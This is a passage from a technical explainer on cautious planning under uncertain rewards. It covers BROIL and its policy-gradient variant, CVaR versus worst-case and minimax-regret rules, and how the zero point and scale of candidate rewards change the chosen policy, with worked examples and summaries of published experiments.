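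The agent then computes its policy, the probability of taking action a in state s, by dividing u(s, a) by the sum of u over all actions in s. The problem is a linear program, so standard software can solve it in polynomial time.

### The robot with three options

The running example has only one decision, so the balance condition only requires the three probabilities to add up to one. With α = 0.95, the CVaR part of the objective is σ − 12z₁ − 8z₂. Once σ exceeds the return under either candidate, raising it by another unit adds 1 to this expression and subtracts at least 8, so the solver sets σ to the lower of the two returns. Both candidates are more probable than the tail share of 0.05, so the worse one makes up the whole tail and CVaR equals the lower return.

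Suppose the robot takes route A with probability p and route B otherwise. Its returns are 10p under H1 and 8(1 − p) under H2, and the minimum is highest where these are equal, at p = 4/9. Both returns are then 4.44, which is more than waiting offers, so the robot never waits. For larger p, the worse candidate is H2 and the objective is

λ(3.2 + 2.8p) + (1 − λ) · 8(1 − p),

which changes by 10.8λ − 8 for each unit of p. This slope is negative as long as λ is below 8/10.8, or about 0.74. For every such λ the best policy takes A with probability 4/9. Above that value the best policy always takes A.

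No setting of λ produces a compromise between these two policies. At λ = 0.74 the robot has an expected return of 4.44 under both candidates, and at λ = 0.75 it has 10 under one and 0 under the other. Solutions of linear programs jump like this because they sit at corners of the feasible region. With thousands of candidates there are usually many more corners and the jumps tend to be smaller, but a designer still can't assume that a small change in λ will have a small effect. A robot that couldn't randomize would also jump, from waiting to route A, at λ = 0.5.

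CVaR differs from the minimum once the bad candidate is improbable. If H2 had a posterior probability of 0.01, the worst 5% of the posterior for route A would consist of that 0.01 and 0.04 from H1. The CVaR of route A would be (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 8, and the robot would always take A even at λ = 0. It starts to mix the routes only when the probability of H2 exceeds 0.028. CVaR also depends less on the number of samples. For a bell-shaped posterior and a tail share of 0.05, it settles at about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean as the sample grows, whereas the minimum keeps falling.

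### Machine replacement

BROIL's first test was a standard factory-maintenance problem. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The starting state is random and γ is 0.95. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but Brown and colleagues gave it a gamma distribution whose upper tail lengthens with age, so neglect is increasingly likely to be very expensive. With no demonstrations, the agent used a prior over rewards in place of a posterior. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and set α = 0.99.

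At λ = 1 the policy never repairs the machine, because that gives the highest expected return. As λ falls, the policy repairs with increasing probability. At λ = 0 it chooses at random in states 2 and 3 and always repairs in state 4. The policies with λ below 1 give up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR. The problem favours the method because the agent can avoid a rare, very large loss with only a small drop in expected return.

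The program for this problem has only eight occupancy numbers, two for each state, but 2,000 shortfall variables. With α = 0.99, CVaR is the average over the worst 20 samples, which is much noisier than the mean of all 2,000. For example, if a loss had an exponential distribution with mean 1, the true average over its worst 1% would be 5.6, and an estimate from 2,000 samples would have a standard error of about 0.3, some 14 times that of the estimated mean. An optimizer also tends to exploit such errors, because it selects a policy that does well on these particular 20 samples.

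The optimization is fast. Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid in 119 seconds on average, using SciPy's general-purpose solver on a laptop. This excludes the time needed to infer the reward distribution, which is often longer. They compare their result with a published method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, but that method addresses a different problem, CVaR over chance outcomes with a known reward.

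Chance outcomes are harder to handle because an agent learns about them as it acts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that CVaR over such outcomes doesn't break down into separate steps, and that the best policy generally depends on the history so far. For example, an agent that has already been lucky may be able to take a gamble that an unlucky one should avoid. In BROIL, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, because BROIL averages over chance outcomes under each candidate reward and assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the true reward while acting.

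*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* applies CVaR separately at every step. That also gives a policy of this simple kind, but it reintroduces the extra pessimism of taking the minimum at every step.

### The policy gradient

The linear program needs a list of all states and the exact transition probabilities, and neither is available for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces the program with a learning rule, PG-BROIL. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network. The agent tries out the policy, estimates how the objective changes with θ, and moves θ slightly in the direction that improves the objective.

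Write vᵢ for the policy's return under candidate i. The objective is

λ Σ pᵢ vᵢ + (1 − λ) max over σ of ( σ − Σ pᵢ (σ − vᵢ)₊ / (1 − α) ).

The gradient of the first term is the weighted sum of the gradients ∇vᵢ. The second term contains a maximum over σ. For a fixed policy, the expression is piecewise linear in σ, with breakpoints only at v₁, …, v_N, so one of those values must be the best threshold, σ*, and the agent finds it by trying each.

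Next, the derivation holds σ* fixed and differentiates with respect to θ. A candidate whose return is above σ* has no shortfall and contributes nothing. One whose return is at or below σ* contributes pᵢ ∇vᵢ / (1 − α). Adding the two terms gives

gradient = Σ pᵢ ∇vᵢ ( λ + (1 − λ) Iᵢ / (1 − α) ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if vᵢ ≤ σ* and 0 otherwise.

Finally, the agent estimates each ∇vᵢ from experience in the way that is standard in reinforcement learning. It adds up ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes an action more likely, over the steps of its trial runs. It multiplies each of these by the action's advantage under candidate i, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The sum over candidates can then move inside, so every step of every run gets a single weight:

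w = Σ pᵢ Φᵢ ( λ + (1 − λ) Iᵢ / (1 − α) ),

where Φᵢ is the advantage under candidate i.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, a candidate outside the tail has a multiplier of 0.5 and one inside it has a multiplier of 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5. The policy therefore improves mainly under the rewards where it currently does worst, and the set of such rewards changes as it learns. The agent must score each trial run under all N candidates, but it needs no extra runs, and runs usually take more time or computation than scoring.

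The formula is inaccurate when a few candidates have large probabilities. The multipliers should average one over the posterior, as they do when the candidates with Iᵢ = 1 have a total probability of exactly 1 − α. In the running example, a robot that always takes route A has only H2 in its tail. H2 has probability 0.4, and only 0.05 of that belongs in the tail, but the formula includes all of it. At λ = 0 the formula therefore multiplies ∇v₂ by 0.4/0.05 = 8, although CVaR equals v₂ and the correct factor is 1. A robot trained this way would switch to always taking A at λ ≈ 0.96 instead of 0.74. With many equally likely samples, the error is negligible.

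Finding the best policy is also no longer guaranteed. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that objectives of this type are well behaved as functions of the occupancy measure but generally not as functions of a policy's parameters. A gradient method can therefore stop at a local optimum.

### Tests with a known distribution over rewards

Javed and colleagues began with three simulated tasks in which they specified the reward distribution themselves.

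In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. The reward is b times the cart's position, where b is equally likely to be any of seven values from −1 to 0.2. The mean of b is −0.4, so the left side of the track, where positions are negative, is best on average, but it earns negative reward if b is 0.2. The centre earns zero whatever b is. At position −1 the mean reward is 0.4 and the worst is −0.2, so moving left scores higher than staying at the centre under the exact objective once λ exceeds 1/3. As λ decreased, the learned policies had lower expected return and better CVaR. But each value of b has a probability of 1/7, nearly three times the tail share of 0.05, so the formula above overweights the tail and λ doesn't have quite its stated meaning here.

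In pointmass navigation, a simulated vehicle heads for a goal and can take a short cut through gray regions, which might be grass that hides mud or holes. Its reward falls with the squared distance to the goal, and it receives an uncertain amount b for entering a gray region:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean of b is +5, and the paper describes gray regions as favourable on average, so b must be a bonus, although the printed reward equation subtracts it. Subtracting b would make it a penalty and leave −50 as the worst outcome. With b as a bonus and λ = 0.5, entering gray terrain counts as 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 500 = −247.5, so even a 5% chance of disaster outweighs the positive average. The trained vehicle drove straight through the gray regions at high λ, partly avoided them at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided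 them at low λ.

The policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 in both expected return and CVaR. Training must have failed to find the optimum at λ = 0, because the objective there is CVaR itself and no policy can have a higher CVaR than the optimum. Javed and colleagues report that training can be unstable near λ = 0. They suspect the cause is the factor Iᵢ, which switches a candidate's extra weight on or off abruptly. In the running example, this could happen because the best cautious policy gives equal returns under H1 and H2, so a small step past it puts the other candidate in the tail and reverses the direction of the next step. The entropic risk measure, which is smoother, gave similar results.

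In the third task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target on a table. Inside a red area the arm receives a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing extra. The arm entered this area in fewer episodes as λ decreased.

### Tests with rewards learned from preferences

In the remaining experiments the agent had to infer its reward distribution from ranked pairs of demonstrations. Javed and colleagues chose the rankings themselves in the first task, and in the other two they ranked the demonstrations by the true reward or by the game's score. They used an existing method, Bayesian REX, to turn the rankings into a posterior, which they reduced to 20 samples. They compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator,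 and RAIL is a version of GAIL that is averse to bad chance outcomes. Preference-based reinforcement learning plans for the single most likely reward. Bayesian REX itself plans for the mean reward. Its comparison with PG-BROIL is the most informative because the two methods infer rewards in the same way and differ only in their caution.

TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray border. It received three ranked pairs of demonstrations, which one of the researchers had produced by remote control. In the second Reacher task, the arm received five ranked pairs in which it never entered the uncertain area. The target then moved, and the uncertain area sometimes lay in the way. The table gives averages with one standard deviation:

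| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in gray border | Reacher: steps in uncertain area | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
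| Mean reward (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The TrashBot figures come from 10 random seeds and the Reacher figures from only 3, with 100 test episodes for each seed in TrashBot.

The advantage in pieces collected in TrashBot is large compared with the spread. It comes more from a misleading feature than from avoiding danger. In the demonstrations, being in the white area correlated with a higher ranking, so the mean reward weighted it about as heavily as collecting trash. A robot that planned for the mean could score well just by staying in the white area. But some candidate rewards gave the area a negative weight, and a robot that only stayed there did badly under them. To do well under most of the candidates, a robot had to collect trash. Part of the gap may also come from training, since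 Javed and colleagues suspect that the policy for the most likely reward got stuck in a local optimum.

The evidence that TrashBot avoids the gray border is weaker. A second table in the paper's appendix reports that PG-BROIL collected 9.20 ± 2.19 pieces of trash but spent 2.04 ± 5.94 steps in the border, about 20 times the main result. In the same table, after 82 times as much training, GAIL spent 0.35 steps there but collected only 3.3 pieces.

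Reacher resembles Lavaland more closely. No demonstration had shown the uncertain area, so its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the arm often entered the area when it planned for that mean. With PG-BROIL, it stayed out most of the time. The arm spent similar amounts of time at the target under both methods, given the spread in the results.

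The team also tested PG-BROIL on the Atari game Boxing, using four ranked demonstrations and three seeds. The score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5, while the other methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean reward gave heavy weight to landing hits, so an agent trained on it stayed close to its opponent and got hit in return.

The choice of λ favours PG-BROIL in these comparisons. Javed and colleagues report the best λ they found for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), and used 0.15 for Reacher. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ by true performance, and these values are too far apart to suggest a default. Javed and colleagues also found that α had to exceed 0.8 before λ made any noticeable difference.

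The experiments also hardly test whether CVaR's averaging over a tail is better than taking the minimum. In CartPole, pointmass navigation and the first Reacher task, the worst candidate has at least as much probability as the tail share, so CVaR equals the minimum. The same is true for TrashBot, where the tail share of 0.05 is one sample out of 20. In Boxing and the second Reacher task, the tail contains only two samples. The results do support combining the mean with a worst case.

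### Dependence on the posterior

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, the reviewers liked the linear program, and one called it a potentially influential idea, but they found the experiments small. PG-BROIL partly addressed this a year later by moving to continuous tasks. One reviewer also asked how the method performs if the prior or posterior is wrong, another asked how errors from approximate sampling affect the policy, and a third doubted that CVaR was the best way to adjust caution.

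In the running example, a small error in the posterior can change the robot's plan. With a tail share of 0.05 and λ = 0, the robot hedges if it assigns H2 a probability of 0.03 and ignores H2 if it assigns 0.02. Few inference methods can estimate small probabilities that accurately. A worst-case planner avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probabilities, but its set of candidates must include H2.

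The grid experiments by Bajgar and colleagues offer some evidence on the reviewers' questions. They repeated the comparison of mean and CVaR planning with less accurate posteriors and judged every policy against an accurate posterior. With their own fast approximation, which was well calibrated overall, planning for CVaR raised the average over the worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. It lowered the average over the whole posterior from 106.4 to 89.6 and the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. Bajgar and colleagues take the small gain in the tail as a sign that their approximation is less accurate there than at the mean.

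Caution helped a great deal with AVRIL, the overconfident method. The policy optimised for AVRIL's mean reward had a true return of −22.2, worse than random behaviour, while the policy optimised for its CVaR had a true return of 36.7. The average over the worst tenth rose from −86.3 to 14.0. In these grids, caution made up for some of the damage from bad inference, but the cautious AVRIL policy still did far worse than either policy based on a better posterior.

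A posterior can also be correct about each state's reward and still misjudge the tail of the return, because the return sums rewards whose errors may be correlated. Suppose a route crosses 25 cells and the reward of each has a standard deviation of 1. The return has a standard deviation of 5 if the errors are independent, since they largely cancel, and 25 if all the cells share the same error. BROIL accounts for such correlations when each sample is a complete reward function from a joint posterior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns a distribution over rewards and a risk-aware policy together, leaves correlations between the rewards of different states and actions to future work.

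Reward inference has scaled up faster than cautious planning. Javed and colleagues left learning from raw pixels to future work. Bajgar and colleagues have since inferred reward posteriors from the screen images of two Atari games, but they compared CVaR with the mean only on the small grids. In language-model training, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that risk-averse objectives, including CVaR, consistently improved results on the worst quarter of evaluation samples, most of all where safety and preference labels disagreed. Because this result concerns the worst evaluation samples rather than the worst candidate rewards, it doesn't show how well BROIL would work at that scale.

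## The zero point and scale of each candidate reward

Worst-case planning and CVaR both focus on the candidate rewards under which a policy does badly, which requires comparing the policy's returns across candidates. Behaviour provides little basis for this comparison. It can't reveal a candidate's zero point, because adding a constant to a reward leaves the best plan unchanged, and it fixes the scale only for an assumed β. A cautious planner still has to use a specific zero point and scale for each candidate, and the policy it chooses can depend on them.

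Write a policy's return under candidate i as aᵢvᵢ + kᵢ, where aᵢ is a positive scale and kᵢ is a constant. The average over the posterior is

Σ pᵢaᵢvᵢ + Σ pᵢkᵢ.

The second sum is the same for every policy, so a planner that maximizes the average return can ignore it. The constants can't be separated from the lowest return, min over i of (aᵢvᵢ + kᵢ), in the same way, because raising k for one candidate may make a different candidate the worst one. They are guaranteed not to affect the choice of policy only if all the candidates share the same constant.

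The function Φ from the first section, which changes rewards without changing behaviour, also adds such a constant. In a task that never ends, the discounted additions along any trajectory sum to Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, and everything after the first term cancels. Every policy therefore gains the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

The running example shows how much the zero point matters. Under each candidate reward, the table subtracts one option's return from the returns of all three options. Each pair gives the results under H1 and H2.

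| Measured against | A | B | C | Best worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | (10, −8) | (0, 0) | (3, −5) | Always B |
| Route A | (0, 0) | (−10, 8) | (−7, 3) | Always A |
| Waiting (C) | (7, −3) | (−3, 5) | (0, 0) | A with probability 4/9, otherwise B |

If the robot knew which candidate reward was right, it would behave the same way in all three rows. A planner that maximizes the average takes route A in every row, because A's average is always 2.8 higher than B's, but the worst-case planner gives a different answer in each row.

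The scale of each candidate reward also affects the plan. If every return under H2 is ten times larger, route B is worth 80 there, and the best worst-case mixture takes A with probability 8/9 instead of 4/9. A 1/9 chance of taking B already earns 8.9 under H2, so the planner can use the remaining probability to improve its return under H1. A planner that maximizes the average instead switches from A to B, because B now averages 32 and A averages 6. Adding a constant to all returns under one hypothesis therefore doesn't change which plan has the highest mean reward, but rescaling them can.

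### Reference points in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from the features of both leaves the reward posterior unchanged, because the posterior doesn't depend on such shifts, but it makes the second action worth zero under every candidate reward. The first action is then worth less than zero under any candidate that gives the second a higher reward. A worst-case planner therefore takes the second action unless the first is better under every sampled candidate. Subtracting the first action's features instead would favour the first action in the same way. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so an engineer's choice of how to encode the terrain could determine what the robot does.

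Their remedy is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from the return under candidate i before taking the minimum. They tried three:

- The initial state. Its features become zero, so every candidate values it equally. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
- The training feature counts, meaning the average features that the robot collects when it follows the engineer's proxy reward in training. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce that familiar behaviour.
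- The log normalizing constant, cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)), with the sum over all trajectories ξ. The score of a trajectory is then the logarithm of its probability under the maximum-entropy model with weights wᵢ.

The third option is meant to control for how much reward a candidate makes available. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest exponent when one term dominates. In the running example, it is 10.001 for H1 and 8.007 for H2, where the best returns are 10 and 8. On a real map, the third option compares a plan's return with roughly the best return the robot could have achieved, plus an amount that grows with the number of good trajectories.

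The training feature counts worked best as the reference point in the same preliminary comparison that favoured the per-step minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resemble the training maps. Although lava is new, the robot can usually still find a path much like the ones it knew. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. If no familiar path existed, the robot would be comparing its options with behaviour it can't reproduce. A robot that defaults to its initial state needs that state to be safe, which is true of a parked rover but not of a car in a motorway lane.

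The same difficulty arises in learning rewards from preferences. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) consider a fixed set of trajectory pairs in which a person has marked the better trajectory. Their algorithm keeps the reward function that best explains the marks, along with every other that explains them nearly as well, and plans for the worst of these. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts the average reward of a reference set of trajectories. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so without this subtraction the worst case could depend on a constant that no amount of data would reveal. They recommend using one side of the compared pairs as the reference. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reference essential for the same reason.

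A planner's reference point can also be a side effect of an assumption. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which concerns training language models on human feedback, includes a proof that takes the worst case over a region of reward weights. The proof assumes that the features average zero, so the average response is worth zero under every candidate.

### Baseline regret and the red-and-white gridworld

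BROIL's optional reference point is the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues define baseline regret as a policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same candidate:

Rᵢ · u − wᵢ · μ_E,

where μ_E holds the average discounted feature counts of the demonstrations. Despite the name, higher values are better. Any constant in candidate i appears in both terms and cancels, provided it adds the same amount to each. The demonstrator's average return is the same whatever the robot does, so the baseline has no effect on the mean part of the objective and changes only the CVaR part.

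If the robot can follow the demonstrator's policy, which has a margin of zero under every candidate, then the policy with the best worst-case margin never does worse than the demonstrator under any candidate in the set. This guarantee is valuable when the demonstrator is competent, but it can leave little room for improvement. If the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under even one candidate, any other policy does worse under that candidate, so the worst-case planner copies the demonstrator. This happened above when the baseline was A or B. CVaR can allow a different policy when that candidate is improbable.

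Brown and colleagues compared the forms of BROIL on a small grid of red and white cells. Moves in the four directions always succeed, the bottom right cell is terminal, and γ is 0.95. Both colours carry unknown penalties. The agent sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells and ends at the terminal cell. This suggests that white is better than red and that reaching the terminal cell is good, but it doesn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest path to the terminal cell crosses red. The experimenters drew 2,000 posterior samples given this demonstration, with β = 10, and set α = 0.95.

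The robust form, which uses the plain return, takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right when λ = 0. The baseline-regret form avoids all red cells at λ = 0 and takes shortcuts more readily as λ rises. At λ = 1 both forms plan for the mean reward and cut through the red cells. The robust policy also departs from the demonstration in one cell the demonstrator visited. The softmax model allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and with a much larger β the robust policy matches every demonstrated action.

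An invented case shows how the form without a baseline can be the one that enters the unfamiliar red cell. The short cut crosses one red cell and two white ones, the detour crosses six white ones, and the demonstrator, who started elsewhere, crossed five white ones. Rewards are not discounted.

| Candidate | Short cut | Detour | Demonstrator | Short cut minus demonstrator | Detour minus demonstrator |
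|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White costs 0.6, red costs 0.8 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| White costs 0, red costs 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Lowest value | −2.0 | −3.6 | | −1.0 | −0.6 |

In plain returns, both routes do worst under the first candidate because it gives every cell a large penalty, and the short cut loses less under it. The demonstrator also did badly under that candidate, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes most of the loss. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, and the detour is safer against that. Brown and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that the robust policy has to guard against samples in which white has a large penalty and red only a slightly larger one.

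They also ran two older methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping actions as random as possible. It sometimes took shortcuts through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), a worst-case method from 2008, always avoided red, but its actions were so random that it didn't always finish quickly.

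Part of LPAL's behaviour comes from a change that Brown and colleagues made. The original method assumes that the designer knows which features are good, so it allows no negative weights and can look for a policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature. Brown and colleagues did not have this knowledge, so they allowed positive and negative weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If a policy beats the demonstrator under some weights, it loses by the same amount under the opposite weights, which are also allowed. Its worst-case margin over the demonstrator is therefore the negative of the largest absolute difference between their counts on any one feature. The best possible worst-case margin is zero, which a policy achieves only if it matches the demonstrator's feature counts exactly.

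Across the posterior samples, both forms of BROIL clearly outperformed the two older methods. The robust policy had the flatter distribution of returns, while the baseline-regret policy followed the demonstrator's returns more closely and did better relative to them in the worst cases. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not choose a true reward, so they judged every policy by the same posterior that BROIL used for planning. Neither older method uses that posterior, and no policy can score higher on BROIL's objective than BROIL's own solution. The experiment is good evidence that the two forms behave differently, but weaker evidence that BROIL would do better under a real person's reward.

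### Minimax regret

The word "regret" has an older meaning in decision theory. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares a policy with the best policy for each candidate reward, rather than with one fixed demonstrator. The policy's regret under a candidate is how much less return it gets than that best policy. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret over the candidates is smallest.

In the running example, the best returns are 10 under H1 and 8 under H2, so the regrets are:

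| Option | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, a robot that cannot randomize waits, and its largest regret is 7. If it can randomize and takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its regrets are 10(1 − p) and 8p. The larger of these is smallest at p = 5/9, where both are 4.44. The worst-case return rule took A with probability 4/9. Minimax regret gives A the higher probability because a wrong choice loses more under H1.

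Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, applied this rule to planning with an imprecise reward. They describe the reward by a set R of possibilities, for example an upper and lower bound for each action in each state. With f and g as occupancy measures, the rule is

choose f to minimize max over g and r of (r · g − r · f), with r in R.

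If a policy f has maximum regret δ over a set R of candidate rewards, no other policy can beat f by more than δ, whichever reward in R is true. The argument for minimizing maximum regret instead of maximizing the worst return is that regret counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. A candidate reward therefore has no special influence just because it gives every policy a low return.

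Minimax regret is harder to compute than the worst return when R is a continuous set, because the adversary chooses both a reward r and a rival policy g, and the objective multiplies the two. Regan and Boutilier solve the problem in rounds. They find the best f against a short list of reward–policy pairs, search for the pair that causes f the most regret, and add it to the list, repeating until no new pair causes more regret than those already listed. The search is slow, and the whole problem is NP-hard. A finite list of sampled rewards, as in BROIL, removes this difficulty. The designer can find the best return for each sample by ordinary planning, subtract it, and solve one linear program.

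For continuous sets, the rival policy is always nondominated, meaning that it is best under at least one reward in R. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier list the nondominated policies in advance. On problems with 64 states, the average number of these policies rose from about 2 with two free reward parameters to 6,116 with eight, and the time to find them rose from about a second to more than 22 hours. The number of states mattered much less. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) found the same set orders of magnitude faster by moving between neighbouring regions of reward space, each of which has its own best policy. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier instead keep an approximate list, adding and removing policies as a user answers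 questions.

The first of these papers also tested using minimax regret to choose questions about the reward. Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b, the midpoint of its current bounds. The most successful strategy was to ask about wide intervals in states that the current policy or its rival often visits. On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, this strategy needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, or fewer than two for each of the 50 unknown rewards. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the intervals, remained at the end, but it did not affect which policy was best.

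The corresponding strategy for the worst-case return did worse, and after the first few questions it was behind even on worst-case return. In a second test, two servers shared three units of computing resources, which gave 900 combinations of state and action. The regret strategy asked about 12% of them, while the worst-case strategy asked about 68%. A low worst-case return can come from rewards that affect every policy equally, and learning about those rewards doesn't help the robot choose a policy.

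Minimax regret has its own drawback, because its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. If route B were closed, the best return under H2 would be 3, and the largest regret would be 3 for A and 7 for waiting. A robot that can't randomize would therefore take A. When B is open, the robot waits instead, even though it doesn't use B.

A theorem from Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) shows why this is hard to avoid. Milnor studied which properties a rule for choosing without probabilities might have. One is column linearity, which means that adding a constant to every option's utility in one state of the world doesn't change the choice. If the states are candidate rewards, a rule with this property is unaffected by their zero points, unlike a cautious planner. Maskin (1979) restates Milnor's result in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social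 Choice*. A rule must average over the states with equal weights if it has column linearity, never picks an option that is worse than another in every state, treats all states alike, and ranks two options without regard to what else is available. A designer who wants caution that doesn't depend on arbitrary zero points therefore has to give up one of the other three properties. Minimax regret has column linearity, but its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.

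### One utility function or several

Most economic models of ambiguity avoid this problem because they keep one utility function and vary the probabilities, so finding the lowest expected utility means comparing numbers on one scale. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the number of black balls is unknown, but a $100 prize is worth the same to the bettor whatever that number is. In reward learning, the candidates are themselves utility functions. We have to assume a shared zero and unit even to say that waiting is worth 3 under either candidate, because no choice the robot observes could show that the two 3s are equal.

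State-dependent utility is a closer economic parallel, where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world, as an umbrella's value depends on the weather. We then can't infer from choices alone how likely a state is and how much is at stake in it. For a planner that averages, only the product pᵢaᵢ matters. If H2's returns in the running example are ten times larger and its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.0625, the averages of all three options rise by a factor of about 1.56, so their ranking stays the same. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities, so they can't offset a change of scale.

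Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider cases where some states are better than others whichever action is chosen. In their example, a firm earns less in a recession than in a boom whatever it does. If the firm follows the worst-case rule, it compares its options only by what they earn in the recession, and would give up 10 in the boom to gain 1 in the recession. The same thing happens to the robot if we subtract 100 from every return under H1. H1 is then always the worst candidate, so the robot always takes A.

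Puppe and Schlag prove that a standard set of axioms singles out the worst-case rule only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. Without overlap, a rule that ignores the bad states satisfies the same axioms. They find that minimax regret needs overlap too. Although it uses only payoff differences within a state, it still depends on a loss of 5 in one state being as bad as a loss of 5 in another.

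Comparisons between people raise the same question. Maskin carries several results over to social choice by treating each state as a person, so that the worst-case rule becomes one that favours whoever is worst off. Applying that rule requires judging who is worst off. Similarly, someone unsure which of two moral theories is right needs to know how a serious wrong under one compares with a serious wrong under the other, and neither theory contains the answer.

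### Remedies for scale

Measuring returns against a baseline cancels any constant added to a candidate reward but doesn't fix the reward's scale. Multiplying a candidate by ten doesn't change whether a policy beats the demonstrator under it, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator still holds. But it can change which of the policies with that guarantee the planner chooses. Minimax regret also depends on scale. If H2's returns are ten times larger, the probability of taking A under minimax regret falls from 5/9 to 1/9, whereas it rose to 8/9 when the planner maximized the worst-case return.

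Brown and colleagues set the scale by giving every sampled weight vector a length of 1, so that the squares of its weights sum to 1. As they point out, scaling a single reward doesn't change its best policy, but the relative scale of the candidates does change the cautious policy. In the running example, with one feature for each option, fixing the length gives a mixture that takes A with probability 0.49. Multiplying H2 by ten beforehand doesn't change this probability, but adding 10 to every option under H2 beforehand raises it to 0.57. The result also depends on the units of the features, since measuring red ground in metres instead of cells would change the lengths.

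A more serious objection is that fixing the length of the weight vector limits how bad anything can be. If red is lava and its penalty is 50 times that of white, the normalized weights are about −1 for red and −0.02 for white. The lava candidate therefore has almost no penalty for white, rather than a catastrophic one for red. In the invented short-cut case above, the plain worst-case rule enters the red cell only because the penalty for red cannot exceed 1. If the second candidate's penalties were 50 times larger, the lowest return of the short cut would be −50 and the planner would take the detour. The same limit may partly explain why the robust form takes the short cut in the red-and-white grid.

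*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the weights to sum to zero and the length of the weight vector to stay below a fixed bound. This makes the true weights identifiable, which the paper's estimation theory needs. The zero-sum condition would be an arbitrary way to set the reference point for a worst case. With one feature per option, it sets the zero of each candidate reward at the average over all the options, and the robot takes A with probability 0.48. Adding a fourth option worth −34 under H1 and 0 under H2 moves the averages so far that the robot always takes B, even though nobody would choose the new option.

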